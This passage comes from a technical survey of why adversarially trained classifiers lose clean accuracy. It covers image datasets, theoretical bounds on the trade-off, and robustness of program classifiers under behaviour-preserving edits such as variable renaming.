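| Both examples and unlabelled inputs | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 1 × 0.1² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.1 |

The altered example tells the learner that the first two weights add up to 1, but not how to divide that sum. The preference for short weight vectors leads to an even split, although the whole sum belongs to the first weight. This creates an error in the second weight, which matters most because ordinary inputs vary most in that coordinate. When $\theta^*_1 + \theta^*_2$ is positive, the altered example raises the ordinary error exactly if

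$$\lambda_2(\theta^*_1 - 3\theta^*_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta^*_1 - \theta^*_2).$$

With the numbers above, this inequality becomes 9 > 3. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were equal, the altered example would have reduced the error. Enough varied examples would also remove the harm, because they would determine every weight.

The last row of the table uses robust self-training. This method trains a standard model, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. In the linear version, the weights must fit the training example and ignore the adversary's change, so here they have the form $(a, 1-a, 1)$. The method chooses the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. The average squared difference is $a^2 + 9(1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 0.9$. An error in the second coordinate's weight increases this difference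 more because that coordinate varies a lot, which can be learned from the unlabelled inputs even though they provide no new correct answers. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a higher ordinary error than the standard model, and its error under attack equals its ordinary error.

They then tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. Compared with plain adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Standard training with the same extra photographs reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust training on the same data fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The extra photographs alone did not recover the lost accuracy, since another method that used them only to make predictions stable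 under attack, without labels from a standard model, had a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

### Limited capacity and conflicting updates

An accurate and robust classifier may exist but be too complex for the network. Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks like this in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. In one of them, each of $n$ coordinates equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. For large $n$, a linear classifier that adds up the coordinates is almost always right. But the sum is typically only about $0.02n$ from zero, and an attacker who can change each coordinate by one half can move it by $n/2$. Nakkiran proved that this attack defeats every linear classifier on a substantial share of inputs. A slightly more complex classifier undoes the attack completely by first rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1.

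Other tasks require far more computation than rounding. Suppose an input contains a string $z$ and an extra number that encodes the label $g(z)$ but is small enough for an attacker to erase. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra number, but a robust one has to compute $g(z)$ from $z$, which for some functions $g$ takes time exponential in the length of $z$. In this example, a large enough classifier could do without the fragile feature and lose no accuracy.

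Very small networks fail under adversarial training and larger ones do better, which fits this explanation. Theory also supports it. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a model whose output may change only slowly with its input needs more parameters to fit the data. Raghunathan and colleagues object that neural networks have enough capacity to fit even randomly labelled training sets. This objection is not decisive, because a network can fit 50,000 training images and their altered versions and still be too small to handle every altered version of new images.

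A newer explanation concerns how networks represent features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a layer with $n$ units can represent more than $n$ features by giving each one its own direction in $n$-dimensional space. These directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature also slightly activates some others. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features a little, and the small side effects add up to a large change in a feature that affects the answer.

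Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the training data, superposition increased and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and it roughly halved the interference between features in the networks they compared. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they measured superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which try to break down a network's internal activity into separate features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks.

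Superposition lets a network act like a larger one, so Gorton and Lewis argue that reducing it lowers capacity and therefore clean accuracy. Their experiments measure adversarial vulnerability and interference between features, so the effect on clean accuracy is still a conjecture.

Training can also fail to find the best solution the network could represent. Zhang and colleagues split the error into ordinary mistakes and answers that change under attack. Adversarial training has to reduce both, and a weight update that reduces one can increase the other. Tsipras and colleagues tried a compromise on CIFAR-10, with half ordinary and half altered images in each batch. Compared with training on altered images only, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. Conflicting updates may themselves result from another cause. In the task Tsipras and colleagues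 constructed, any update that gives fragile features enough weight to raise clean accuracy must harm robustness, however the two losses are combined.

### Perturbation sets that are too wide

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that every input in $S(x)$ has the same correct label as $x$. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the dataset for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the test digit to resemble that match as closely as the perturbation limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results.

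An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the range from black to white, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 30%, which is common for MNIST, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded.

Robust training rewards a classifier for keeping its original answer on such an image, even though that answer is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They examined a network that was correct and certified at the 40% limit on 87% of test images. The certificates are valid, but some of the answers they guarantee are wrong. On the automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with them 12%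 of the time.

Excessive invariance does not necessarily lower clean accuracy. All the networks that Tramèr and colleagues compared, with and without hardening, scored 99% on unaltered MNIST digits. MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, so its test set may have no images like the altered ones that people relabelled. A network can therefore rely on features that are robust and predictive within MNIST but do not define the digit, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8.

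Training for robustness lowers clean accuracy when two real inputs with different labels have overlapping perturbation sets. No classifier can label the shared points correctly for both inputs, and one that gives the same answer throughout both sets mislabels one of the originals. This is probably not the main problem for photographs at the usual perturbation limits, since Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart that these sets don't overlap.

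Narrowing the perturbation set is only a partial remedy, because the difference between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, by replacing the bird with a pineapple and by adding random noise. Both changes are the same size when measured by the sum of squared pixel differences, but only replacing the bird should change the model's answer.

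### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would reduce the cost:

| Explanation | Cost with unlimited data | Cost with a much larger network | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features with no robust substitute | Remains | Remains | Once fragile features are gone from the data, standard training is no more accurate than adversarial training |
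| Too little data | Disappears | Largely remains | Unlabelled inputs, with labels from a standard model, reduce the cost |
| Too little capacity, including superposition | Remains | Shrinks | Wider layers reduce the cost with the same data |
| Conflicting updates alone | Remains | May remain | A better way to combine the losses restores clean accuracy with the same data, network and robustness |
| Perturbation sets that are too wide | Remains | Remains | People give some altered inputs a new label |

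The experiments on training-set size seem to contradict each other. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasing numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when there were more. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

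Both trends may be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in a simple model with small perturbations, the drop in accuracy first grows as data is added and then shrinks to zero. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the drop remains even with unlimited data. A drop that grows over the first few thousand examples is therefore only weak evidence of a permanent one.

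The fragile-feature and superposition explanations are harder to tell apart, because both can explain why networks learned from the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations to those images activated interfering combinations of features that are also useful on ordinary images. They also found that a PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. That fits an attack through interference, but an attack on many weak, fragile features could have the same effect. Widening the network while keeping the training data fixed would be a better test, because it would leave more room for separate features without changing the fragile features in the data.

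## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable in principle?

Whether a model must give up accuracy to become robust depends mainly on how far apart inputs with different labels are. Suppose two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ have different labels, and an attacker can move any input by up to $\epsilon$. If the inputs are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, their perturbation sets $S(x_0)$ and $S(x_1)$ do not overlap, and a classifier can label every point in both correctly. If the distance is between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, the sets overlap and at least one of the inputs is vulnerable, but a classifier can still label both correctly when they are unaltered. Clean accuracy suffers only when the distance is below $\epsilon$, because a classifier that gives the label of $x_0$ throughout $S(x_0)$ then mislabels $x_1$.

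This reasoning also limits how large a necessary loss can be. The Bayes classifier gives every input its most likely label, so no classifier has higher clean accuracy. Let $m$ be the share of inputs that an attacker can move across its decision boundary, the border between the regions it assigns to different labels. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, proved that

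$$A_{\text{clean}}(\text{Bayes}) - A_{\text{clean}}(\text{most robust}) \le m,$$

where the most robust classifier is the one with the highest possible robust accuracy. The proof is short. The Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is at most $m$ below its clean accuracy. The most robust classifier does at least as well under attack, and its clean accuracy cannot be lower than its robust accuracy. If 2% of inputs lie within the attacker's reach of the boundary, robustness need not cost more than 2 points, and if none do, it need not cost anything.

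### Impossibility results

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) showed how to calculate the lowest possible robust error for classes that do overlap. With a finite list of examples, the idea is to pair examples from different classes whose perturbation sets overlap. Every classifier fails on at least one member of each pair, so three separate pairs among 20 examples mean at least three failures. According to Yang and colleagues, such calculations give a minimum robust error of zero on standard image datasets at the usual perturbation limits.

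Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a limit that applies to many distributions of continuous inputs. The theorem has two assumptions. First, the inputs of a class must be concentrated, which means that any region containing a fair share of them is close to almost all the others. Normal distributions have this property, and so do uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube. Second, the classifier must make some errors on the class even without an attack. Let $e$ be its error rate, $p$ the number of coordinates in an input and $\sigma$ the noise level of the class. If the attacker can change each coordinate by $\epsilon \ge \epsilon^*$, then

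$$A_{\text{robust}} \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{p}{2\sigma^2}\,(\epsilon-\epsilon^*)^2\Big), \qquad \epsilon^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{p}}.$$

For a distribution with 3,072 coordinates, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, $\sigma = 1$ and an error rate of 1% give $\epsilon^* = 0.055$. At twice that value, $\epsilon = 0.11$, robust accuracy is at most 1%. A change of 0.11 in one coordinate is small compared with the noise, but 3,072 such changes together move the input by about six times the noise level in a single direction.

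The theorem limits robustness, but it does not establish a trade-off with accuracy. In this example, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% raises $\epsilon^*$ from 0.055 to 0.077, so the theorem allows a more accurate classifier to be more robust. The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. It is also unclear whether real images are concentrated enough for the theorem to apply. Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network with 98% clean accuracy and saw its accuracy fall slowly at first and then sharply, as the theorem predicts. But normally trained networks collapse under attack anyway, and Dohmatob notes that more extensive experiments would be needed.

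The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues object that it is a poor model of image recognition, because its classes overlap and it requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by twice its mean.

### The distance between image classes

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of ImageNet's classes. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

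| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Each distance is between the two closest images with different labels, and all of them exceed twice the perturbation limit. The MNIST classes stay separate even at the more common limit of 0.3. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. In SVHN, they excluded three of 73,257 training images.

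They then proved that when classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. It measures the distance from an input to the closest possible member of each class and picks the nearest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

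The proof depends on the distances between all possible images of different classes, but the table covers only images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that any very similar images with different labels must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, it puts the lowest possible clean error at 3.1–5.2% and the lowest possible robust error at 25.0–32.7%. The CIFAR-10 estimate assumes an attacker limited to changes of 2/255. This is hard to reconcile with the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which has a robust error of 26.3% against an attacker allowed changes four times as large. Any such estimate also depends on assumptions about how uncollected images would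 be labelled.

### Why training may not find such a classifier

The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible cat or dog, but a learner has only a finite sample. Like Schmidt and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do well on their training images but much worse on new ones. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.8% of the training images, and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%.

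One attempt to narrow the gap added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 3$ from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES only from 85.55% to 86.43%, compared with 93.87% for standard training.

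Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task. The existence of a good classifier doesn't establish that, because it may be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set there is a family of tasks with three properties:

- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
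- A simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family.

The network may also have to be impractically large. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) constructs tasks in which the classes are well separated and a linear classifier is perfectly accurate. To achieve low robust error on new inputs, a network may still need to grow exponentially in size with the number of input coordinates. Both results concern constructed tasks, so they show that separation isn't always enough for robust learning, but not that robust learning must fail on photographs.

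### Two definitions of robust error

Some of the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered became different digits. Under the usual definition of robust accuracy, a classifier that correctly recognises the new digit counts as wrong.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed counting only alterations that leave the correct label unchanged. Write $g(x)$ for the correct label of $x$, which for photographs could be the label that people give. A classifier $f$ is robust at an input $x$ with label $y$ if

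$$\begin{aligned} &\text{original-label definition:} && f(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \in S(x),\\ &\text{true-label definition:} && f(x') = g(x') \ \text{ for all } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } g(x') = g(x). \end{aligned}$$

A stricter version of the true-label definition requires $f(x') = g(x')$ throughout $S(x)$, even where the correct label has changed.

An invented example shows the difference. Each input is a number, and the correct label is "high" for 50 or more and "low" otherwise. In the data, 90% of inputs are 48 and 10% are 52, and the attacker can change a number by up to 5.

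| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original label | Robust accuracy, true label | Robust accuracy, stricter true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "high" from 50 upwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "low" | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

To be robust at 48 under the original-label definition, a classifier has to answer "low" for every number from 43 to 53, so it gets 52 wrong. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 90%, and any classifier that reaches it also has 90% clean accuracy. Under either true-label definition, the classifier that switches at 50 has 100% clean and robust accuracy.

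Suggala and colleagues proved this more generally. Suppose the Bayes classifier supplies the correct labels, and training minimises the clean error plus a weighted penalty for errors under attack. With their definition, the best solution has the highest possible clean accuracy, however large the weight. With the original-label definition, the same is true if no inputs lie within the attacker's reach of the Bayes boundary. Otherwise, a large enough weight on robustness lowers clean accuracy.

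They illustrated the condition with points spread evenly over two squares, each 1 unit from the line halfway between them. Each point's label had a 70% chance of matching its square, so the lowest possible clean error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept that error rate as long as the attacker could move points by at most 1 unit. If the attacker could move them farther, the error could rise.

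Even when a classifier can be both accurate and robust, standard training may not produce one. Suggala and colleagues constructed a task in which the data vary in only some of the coordinates. Standard training from a random start reaches zero clean error, but a small change to the other coordinates makes the classifier wrong on at least 95% of inputs. Because the data do not vary in those coordinates, standard training does not remove the random weights on them.

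The true-label definition is hard to apply because it requires the correct label of every altered input. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, suggest a substitute that uses only the training data. For each example, they measure the distance to the nearest example with a different label, and require a constant answer only within half that distance. In the example above, 48 and 52 are 4 apart, so each gets a radius of 2, and the classifier that switches at 50 meets both requirements. They proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier still approaches perfect accuracy as data increase when altered examples within these radii are added, provided that each input has only one possible label. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also traces the trade-off to the demand for a constant answer, and proposes that a model's output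 should change as the correct output changes.

The original-label definition is the right one in some applications. If someone tampers with a thermometer so that it reads 52 when the temperature is 48, the useful answer is still "low", but a classifier that sees only the reading cannot distinguish it from a genuine 52. The resulting loss of accuracy is real, and changing the definition would only hide it. The definitions agree whenever no allowed alteration changes the correct label. Behaviour-preserving edits to a program meet this condition if the label depends only on what the program does.

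### How far robustness moves the best boundary

The original-label definition can also be nearly harmless if the perturbations are small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a bound for tasks with two classes. Let $A_0$ be the region of inputs that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class, and $A_\epsilon$ the region that a classifier with the lowest possible robust error assigns to it. Geometric accuracy refers to how closely these regions match. Morris and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Hausdorff distance $d_H$, the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space,

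$$d_H(A_\epsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\epsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners,}\\ C_1\,\epsilon & \text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

The constants $C_0$ and $C_1$ depend on the data distribution but not on $\epsilon$.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose $A_\epsilon$ extends a distance $D$ beyond the Bayes boundary. Relabelling a ball of radius about $D/2$ around the farthest point would correct some errors. The reduction in error per unit of volume is proportional to $D$, because labels become more certain farther from the boundary. But the ball's surface adds new boundary for an attacker to exploit, which increases error per unit of volume by an amount proportional to $\epsilon/D$. If $D^2$ were much larger than $\epsilon$, relabelling would reduce the total error, so $A_\epsilon$ would not be optimal. $D$ is therefore at most proportional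 to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With a smooth boundary, the ball's radius does not have to shrink with $D$, so the increase in error per unit of volume is proportional to $\epsilon$, and so is the largest possible $D$.

Geometric accuracy differs from clean accuracy, but a small shift in the boundary has little effect on clean accuracy here. The two labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so moving the boundary by a small distance $h$ adds an error of only order $h^2$.

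Morris and Murray had previously proved a bound of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this expression is about 0.998, whereas $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.1. The new bound still depends on the number of coordinates, because $C_1$ grows in proportion to $d$. It could therefore be too loose to be useful for images at the usual perturbation limits.

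The theorem also assumes that inputs occur everywhere, including on the boundary, and that the labels there are uncertain. The image classes that Yang and colleagues measured, by contrast, were well separated.

Most importantly for trained networks, the result concerns the best of all possible classifiers. That avoids the problem in Nakkiran's tasks, where the permitted classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. But a real network can represent only some classifiers, and adversarial training may not find the best of those. Morris and colleagues have a version for finite training sets, but it assumes that the classifier exactly minimizes the robust error on the training set. It also needs roughly $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples if the boundary has corners and $\epsilon^{-2d}$ if it is smooth. With ten coordinates ($d = 10$) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{15}$ or $10^{20}$ examples.

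For normally distributed inputs, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give an algorithm that provably finds an accurate and robust classifier. The benchmark is the best classifier for which the share of inputs within any distance $r$ of the boundary is at most $Kr$. The algorithm's clean error is at most $\delta$ higher than the benchmark's, and the share of inputs within $r$ of its own boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. When $Kr$ is no larger than about $\delta$, the running time is roughly $d^{K^2/\delta^2}$, almost the same as for the best known methods that ignore robustness. In this setting, robustness adds little to either the error or the computing time. But the algorithm fits polynomials, not neural networks, and even for $K = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$ its running time is about $d^{100}$, which is far too long for practical use.

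## What changes when inputs are strings, trees or programs?

How much accuracy an image classifier has to lose to become robust depends on how far apart images with different labels are, because an attacker can change any image slightly. An attacker who alters a program instead chooses from a set of permitted edits, such as renaming a variable. A robust classifier for programs has to lose accuracy only if those edits can remove evidence about the label that is not found elsewhere in the program.

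### From small distances to permitted edits

An image's perturbation set is usually a ball of radius $\epsilon$, in which every point is a valid image and an attacker can take arbitrarily small steps. A program can only be changed in discrete steps, such as renaming a parameter. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicts the type of each value in a program, such as number or string. Renaming the parameter `hex` to `color` changes no types, but the network then predicts the wrong types for the parameter and for a call to `substring`. It also becomes much less confident about two types that it still predicts correctly.

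A single renaming can change many positions at once, and a series of edits can change a program greatly by any numerical measure. In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) studied models that identify who wrote a program. Attacks that preserved the program's behaviour changed one network's input features by an average of 61% of their overall size. By comparison, attacks on CIFAR-10 images are usually limited to changing each pixel by about 3% of its range.

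A perturbation set for text or code can be defined by rewrite rules, each with a limit on how often the attacker may use it, as in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). For example, a rule that deletes a common word at most once can turn "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school". Neither is grammatical, but a reader would still understand both. A compiler rejects ungrammatical code, so an attack on code also has to check that every altered program obeys the language's grammar.

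People have to judge whether an altered image still shows the same thing, whereas the definition of a programming language can establish whether a given kind of edit preserves behaviour in all programs. Researchers often describe code as having a formal channel, which determines what the computer does, and a natural channel, the names and comments that explain the code to people. According to *NatGen* (2022), behaviour-preserving edits are possible because the formal channel is precise.

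The guarantee holds only if the software makes the edits correctly. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) lists 94 such edits from 28 publications. The researchers could use only 16 of the 39 available to them, partly because of errors in unusual cases, and they recommend proofs of correctness. Wang and colleagues left out an edit that moves a function's body into the code that calls it and then deletes the function, because other files may still need the function.

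### The least possible cost

If an attacker can make any number of edits and can reverse each of them, programs fall into equivalence classes. Two programs belong to the same class if edits can turn one into the other. The perturbation set of a program $x$ is the whole class that contains it, so $S(x) = [x]$.

The smallest possible cost follows from elementary reasoning. Without an attacker, the best classifier gives each program its most likely label, and is right with probability $\max_y P(y \mid x)$. A fully robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout a class, so its answer can depend only on $[x]$. The best it can do is choose the most common label in the class, which is right with probability $\max_y P(y \mid [x])$. Averaged over all programs, the difference is

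$$\text{least cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid [x])\big].$$

The second term is also the highest possible robust accuracy. If a classifier gives two different answers within a class, the attacker can always pick a version it gets wrong, so its robust accuracy on that class is zero.

Wang and colleagues write the second term as a sum over classes and call the lost accuracy the "price of robustness". They prove that allowing one more edit never reduces this loss. The new edit may join two classes, and if their most likely labels differ, a robust classifier must now get one of them wrong.

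Here is an example with invented numbers. A group of programs all find the position of an item in a list. Programmers named 60% of them `indexOf` and 40% `search`, and the task is to predict that name. Each program also contains a variable called either `pos` or `found`. The variable is `pos` in 90% of the `indexOf` programs and `found` in 90% of the `search` programs.

| Share of all programs | Named `indexOf` | Named `search` |
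|---|---|---|
| Variable is `pos` | 54% | 4% |
| Variable is `found` | 6% | 36% |

The best ordinary classifier predicts from the variable's name and is right 54 + 36 = 90% of the time. An attacker who can rename the variable can make it wrong every time. The best fully robust classifier ignores the name and always answers `indexOf`, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 60%. Full robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by 30 points, and neither more data nor a larger network can reduce that loss.

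Giving up a fragile feature lowers accuracy only if the feature changes the best guess. If the variable agreed with the label just 55% of the time, it would still be evidence. But among programs with `found`, the name `indexOf` would still be more common than `search` (27% of all programs against 22%). The ordinary classifier would also predict `indexOf` every time, so robustness would not reduce accuracy. In this example, robustness reduces accuracy only when the agreement exceeds 60%.

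A classifier can be robust in some classes by ignoring names, and still use names in others. In the class above, ignoring names gains 60 points of robustness and loses 30 points of accuracy, or 2 points gained per point lost. Suppose that in another class one label covers 95% of programs and names raise accuracy to 97%. Ignoring names there gains 95 points of robustness and loses 2 points of accuracy. If a classifier starts with the classes that lose the least accuracy per point of robustness, it gains much more robustness for the first points of accuracy it loses than for the last. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar pattern with TRADES on images.

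The formula compares two ideal classifiers based on the true probabilities, and a trained network is usually less accurate than both. Suppose the ideal accuracy is 90% without an attacker and 85% with full robustness, but standard training reaches only 70%. Hardening could then raise the network's accuracy, even though full robustness lowers the ideal accuracy by 5 points.

### Labels set by behaviour and labels set by convention

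If a program's label depends only on its behaviour, and the permitted edits preserve behaviour, every program in a class has the same label. Both terms of the formula are then 1, so the minimum accuracy cost is zero. Labels of this kind include whether a program causes an integer overflow and the types in Bielik and Vechev's example, which renaming cannot change.

The name of a method is different, because programmers choose it by convention. Two methods that do the same thing can have different names, and the surrounding variable names show which words the programmer prefers. Hiding the variable names therefore removes evidence about the label, which is the method name.

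Authorship attribution is an extreme case because the label depends on personal style. An attacker who can replace `for` loops with `while` loops, or one way of printing text with another, changes the features that distinguish one programmer from another. When Wang and colleagues converted programs to a standard form before classification, one network's clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 78.7%. They left variable and function names unchanged because standardising them could remove too much evidence of authorship.

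Some tasks depend on both behaviour and convention. A code summary, for example, should explain what the programmer was trying to do, and the names may show this more clearly than the operations. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a language model that summarised a program's purpose when it had the original names, but only narrated the code line by line without them.

Removing names also made language models worse at predicting what programs do when they run. The loss in summarisation may be partly unavoidable, because names carry information about intent that the operations don't. But names have no effect on a program's output, so nothing in the formula implies that a robust model should be worse at predicting it. Shen and colleagues found that renaming affected type inference less when the nearby code was enough to work out the type.

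In practice, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy only if its input contains the behaviour that determines the label. Wang and colleagues describe a malware detector that uses only static features, which it can read from a file without running it. A file-compression tool and a piece of ransomware may have identical static features. If the makers of compression tools agree on a harmless marker, an ordinary classifier can use it to tell the two apart. But ransomware authors can copy the marker, so a robust classifier cannot rely on it.

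The correct answer may also be too hard to compute. Bielik and Vechev point out that predicting properties of programs is usually undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. A network with limited computing power might therefore benefit from a helpful variable name even when the program's behaviour alone determines the label. Finding the worst version of an input can also be hard. Wang and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard for arbitrary edit rules, which makes it at least as hard as the corresponding NP-hard problem for images.

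Recognising equivalent programs can make classification easier, though. Wang and colleagues constructed a task with five yes-or-no features, two of which record calls to interchangeable functions. A linear classifier adds both weights when a program uses both functions, although the second call makes no difference to the label. They proved that no linear classifier can label every input correctly until the two features are merged.

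Finally, a learner may have too little data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives tasks where this makes robust learning fail, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. In those tasks, $d-1$ features with values +1 or −1 determine the label, and one fragile feature reveals it directly. Learning to predict the label without the fragile feature can take exponentially many examples in $d$. Exponentially many examples are always enough if the inputs are bounded and some classifier is robust by a fixed margin.

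### Limited and one-way edits

The formula no longer holds if the attacker can make only a limited number of edits. If the attacker can delete one word, "They are at school" can become "They at school", and "They at school" can become "They school", but "They are at school" can't become "They school" because that takes two deletions. As with images, the perturbation sets overlap without being identical.

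Such a limit can eliminate the accuracy cost. Suppose four equally common versions of a program, A, B, C and D, form a chain in which one edit turns each version into the next or back. A and B are labeled `indexOf`, and C and D are labeled `search`. With unlimited edits, a fully robust classifier has to give all four the same label, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 50%. With one edit, a classifier can label all four correctly and be robust on A and D. Its robust accuracy is again 50%, the highest possible, but its clean accuracy is 100%.

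*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) shows how to compute the highest possible robust accuracy on any finite set of examples, for any given attacker. The method assigns each example a probability of being classified correctly under attack. If the attacker can turn several examples with different labels into the same input, their probabilities can add up to at most 1, because any answer for that input is correct for at most one of them. A linear program then finds the highest average probability within these limits. In the example above, A conflicts with C, and B conflicts with C and D, so at most two of the four can be correct.

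The formula can also fail if the attacker can't reverse the edits. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of input that all have different labels. Suppose an attacker can add either of two function calls to a plain program but cannot remove them. Plain programs make up 2% of the data, and programs with each call make up 49%. A classifier that gives all three kinds the same answer is right at most 49% of the time. One that labels each kind correctly has a robust accuracy of 98%, because attacks can succeed only on the plain programs. Wang and colleagues prove that if the edits are reversible, giving the same answer to every input in a class never lowers the best possible robust accuracy.

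### Rounding away small changes

Most proofs about discrete inputs use features with only two possible values, which might record whether a program calls each of a list of functions. Schmidt and colleagues studied such features in what they call the Bernoulli model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden pattern $\theta^*$ gives each of the $d$ features a sign:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} y\,\theta^*_i & \text{with probability } 1/2+\tau \\ -y\,\theta^*_i & \text{with probability } 1/2-\tau \end{cases}$$

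As in their Gaussian model, one labelled example can be enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The condition here is that $\tau$ is at least a certain constant times $d^{-1/4}$. If an attacker can change every feature by any amount below 1, rounding undoes the changes, as in Nakkiran's task, so the same example is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

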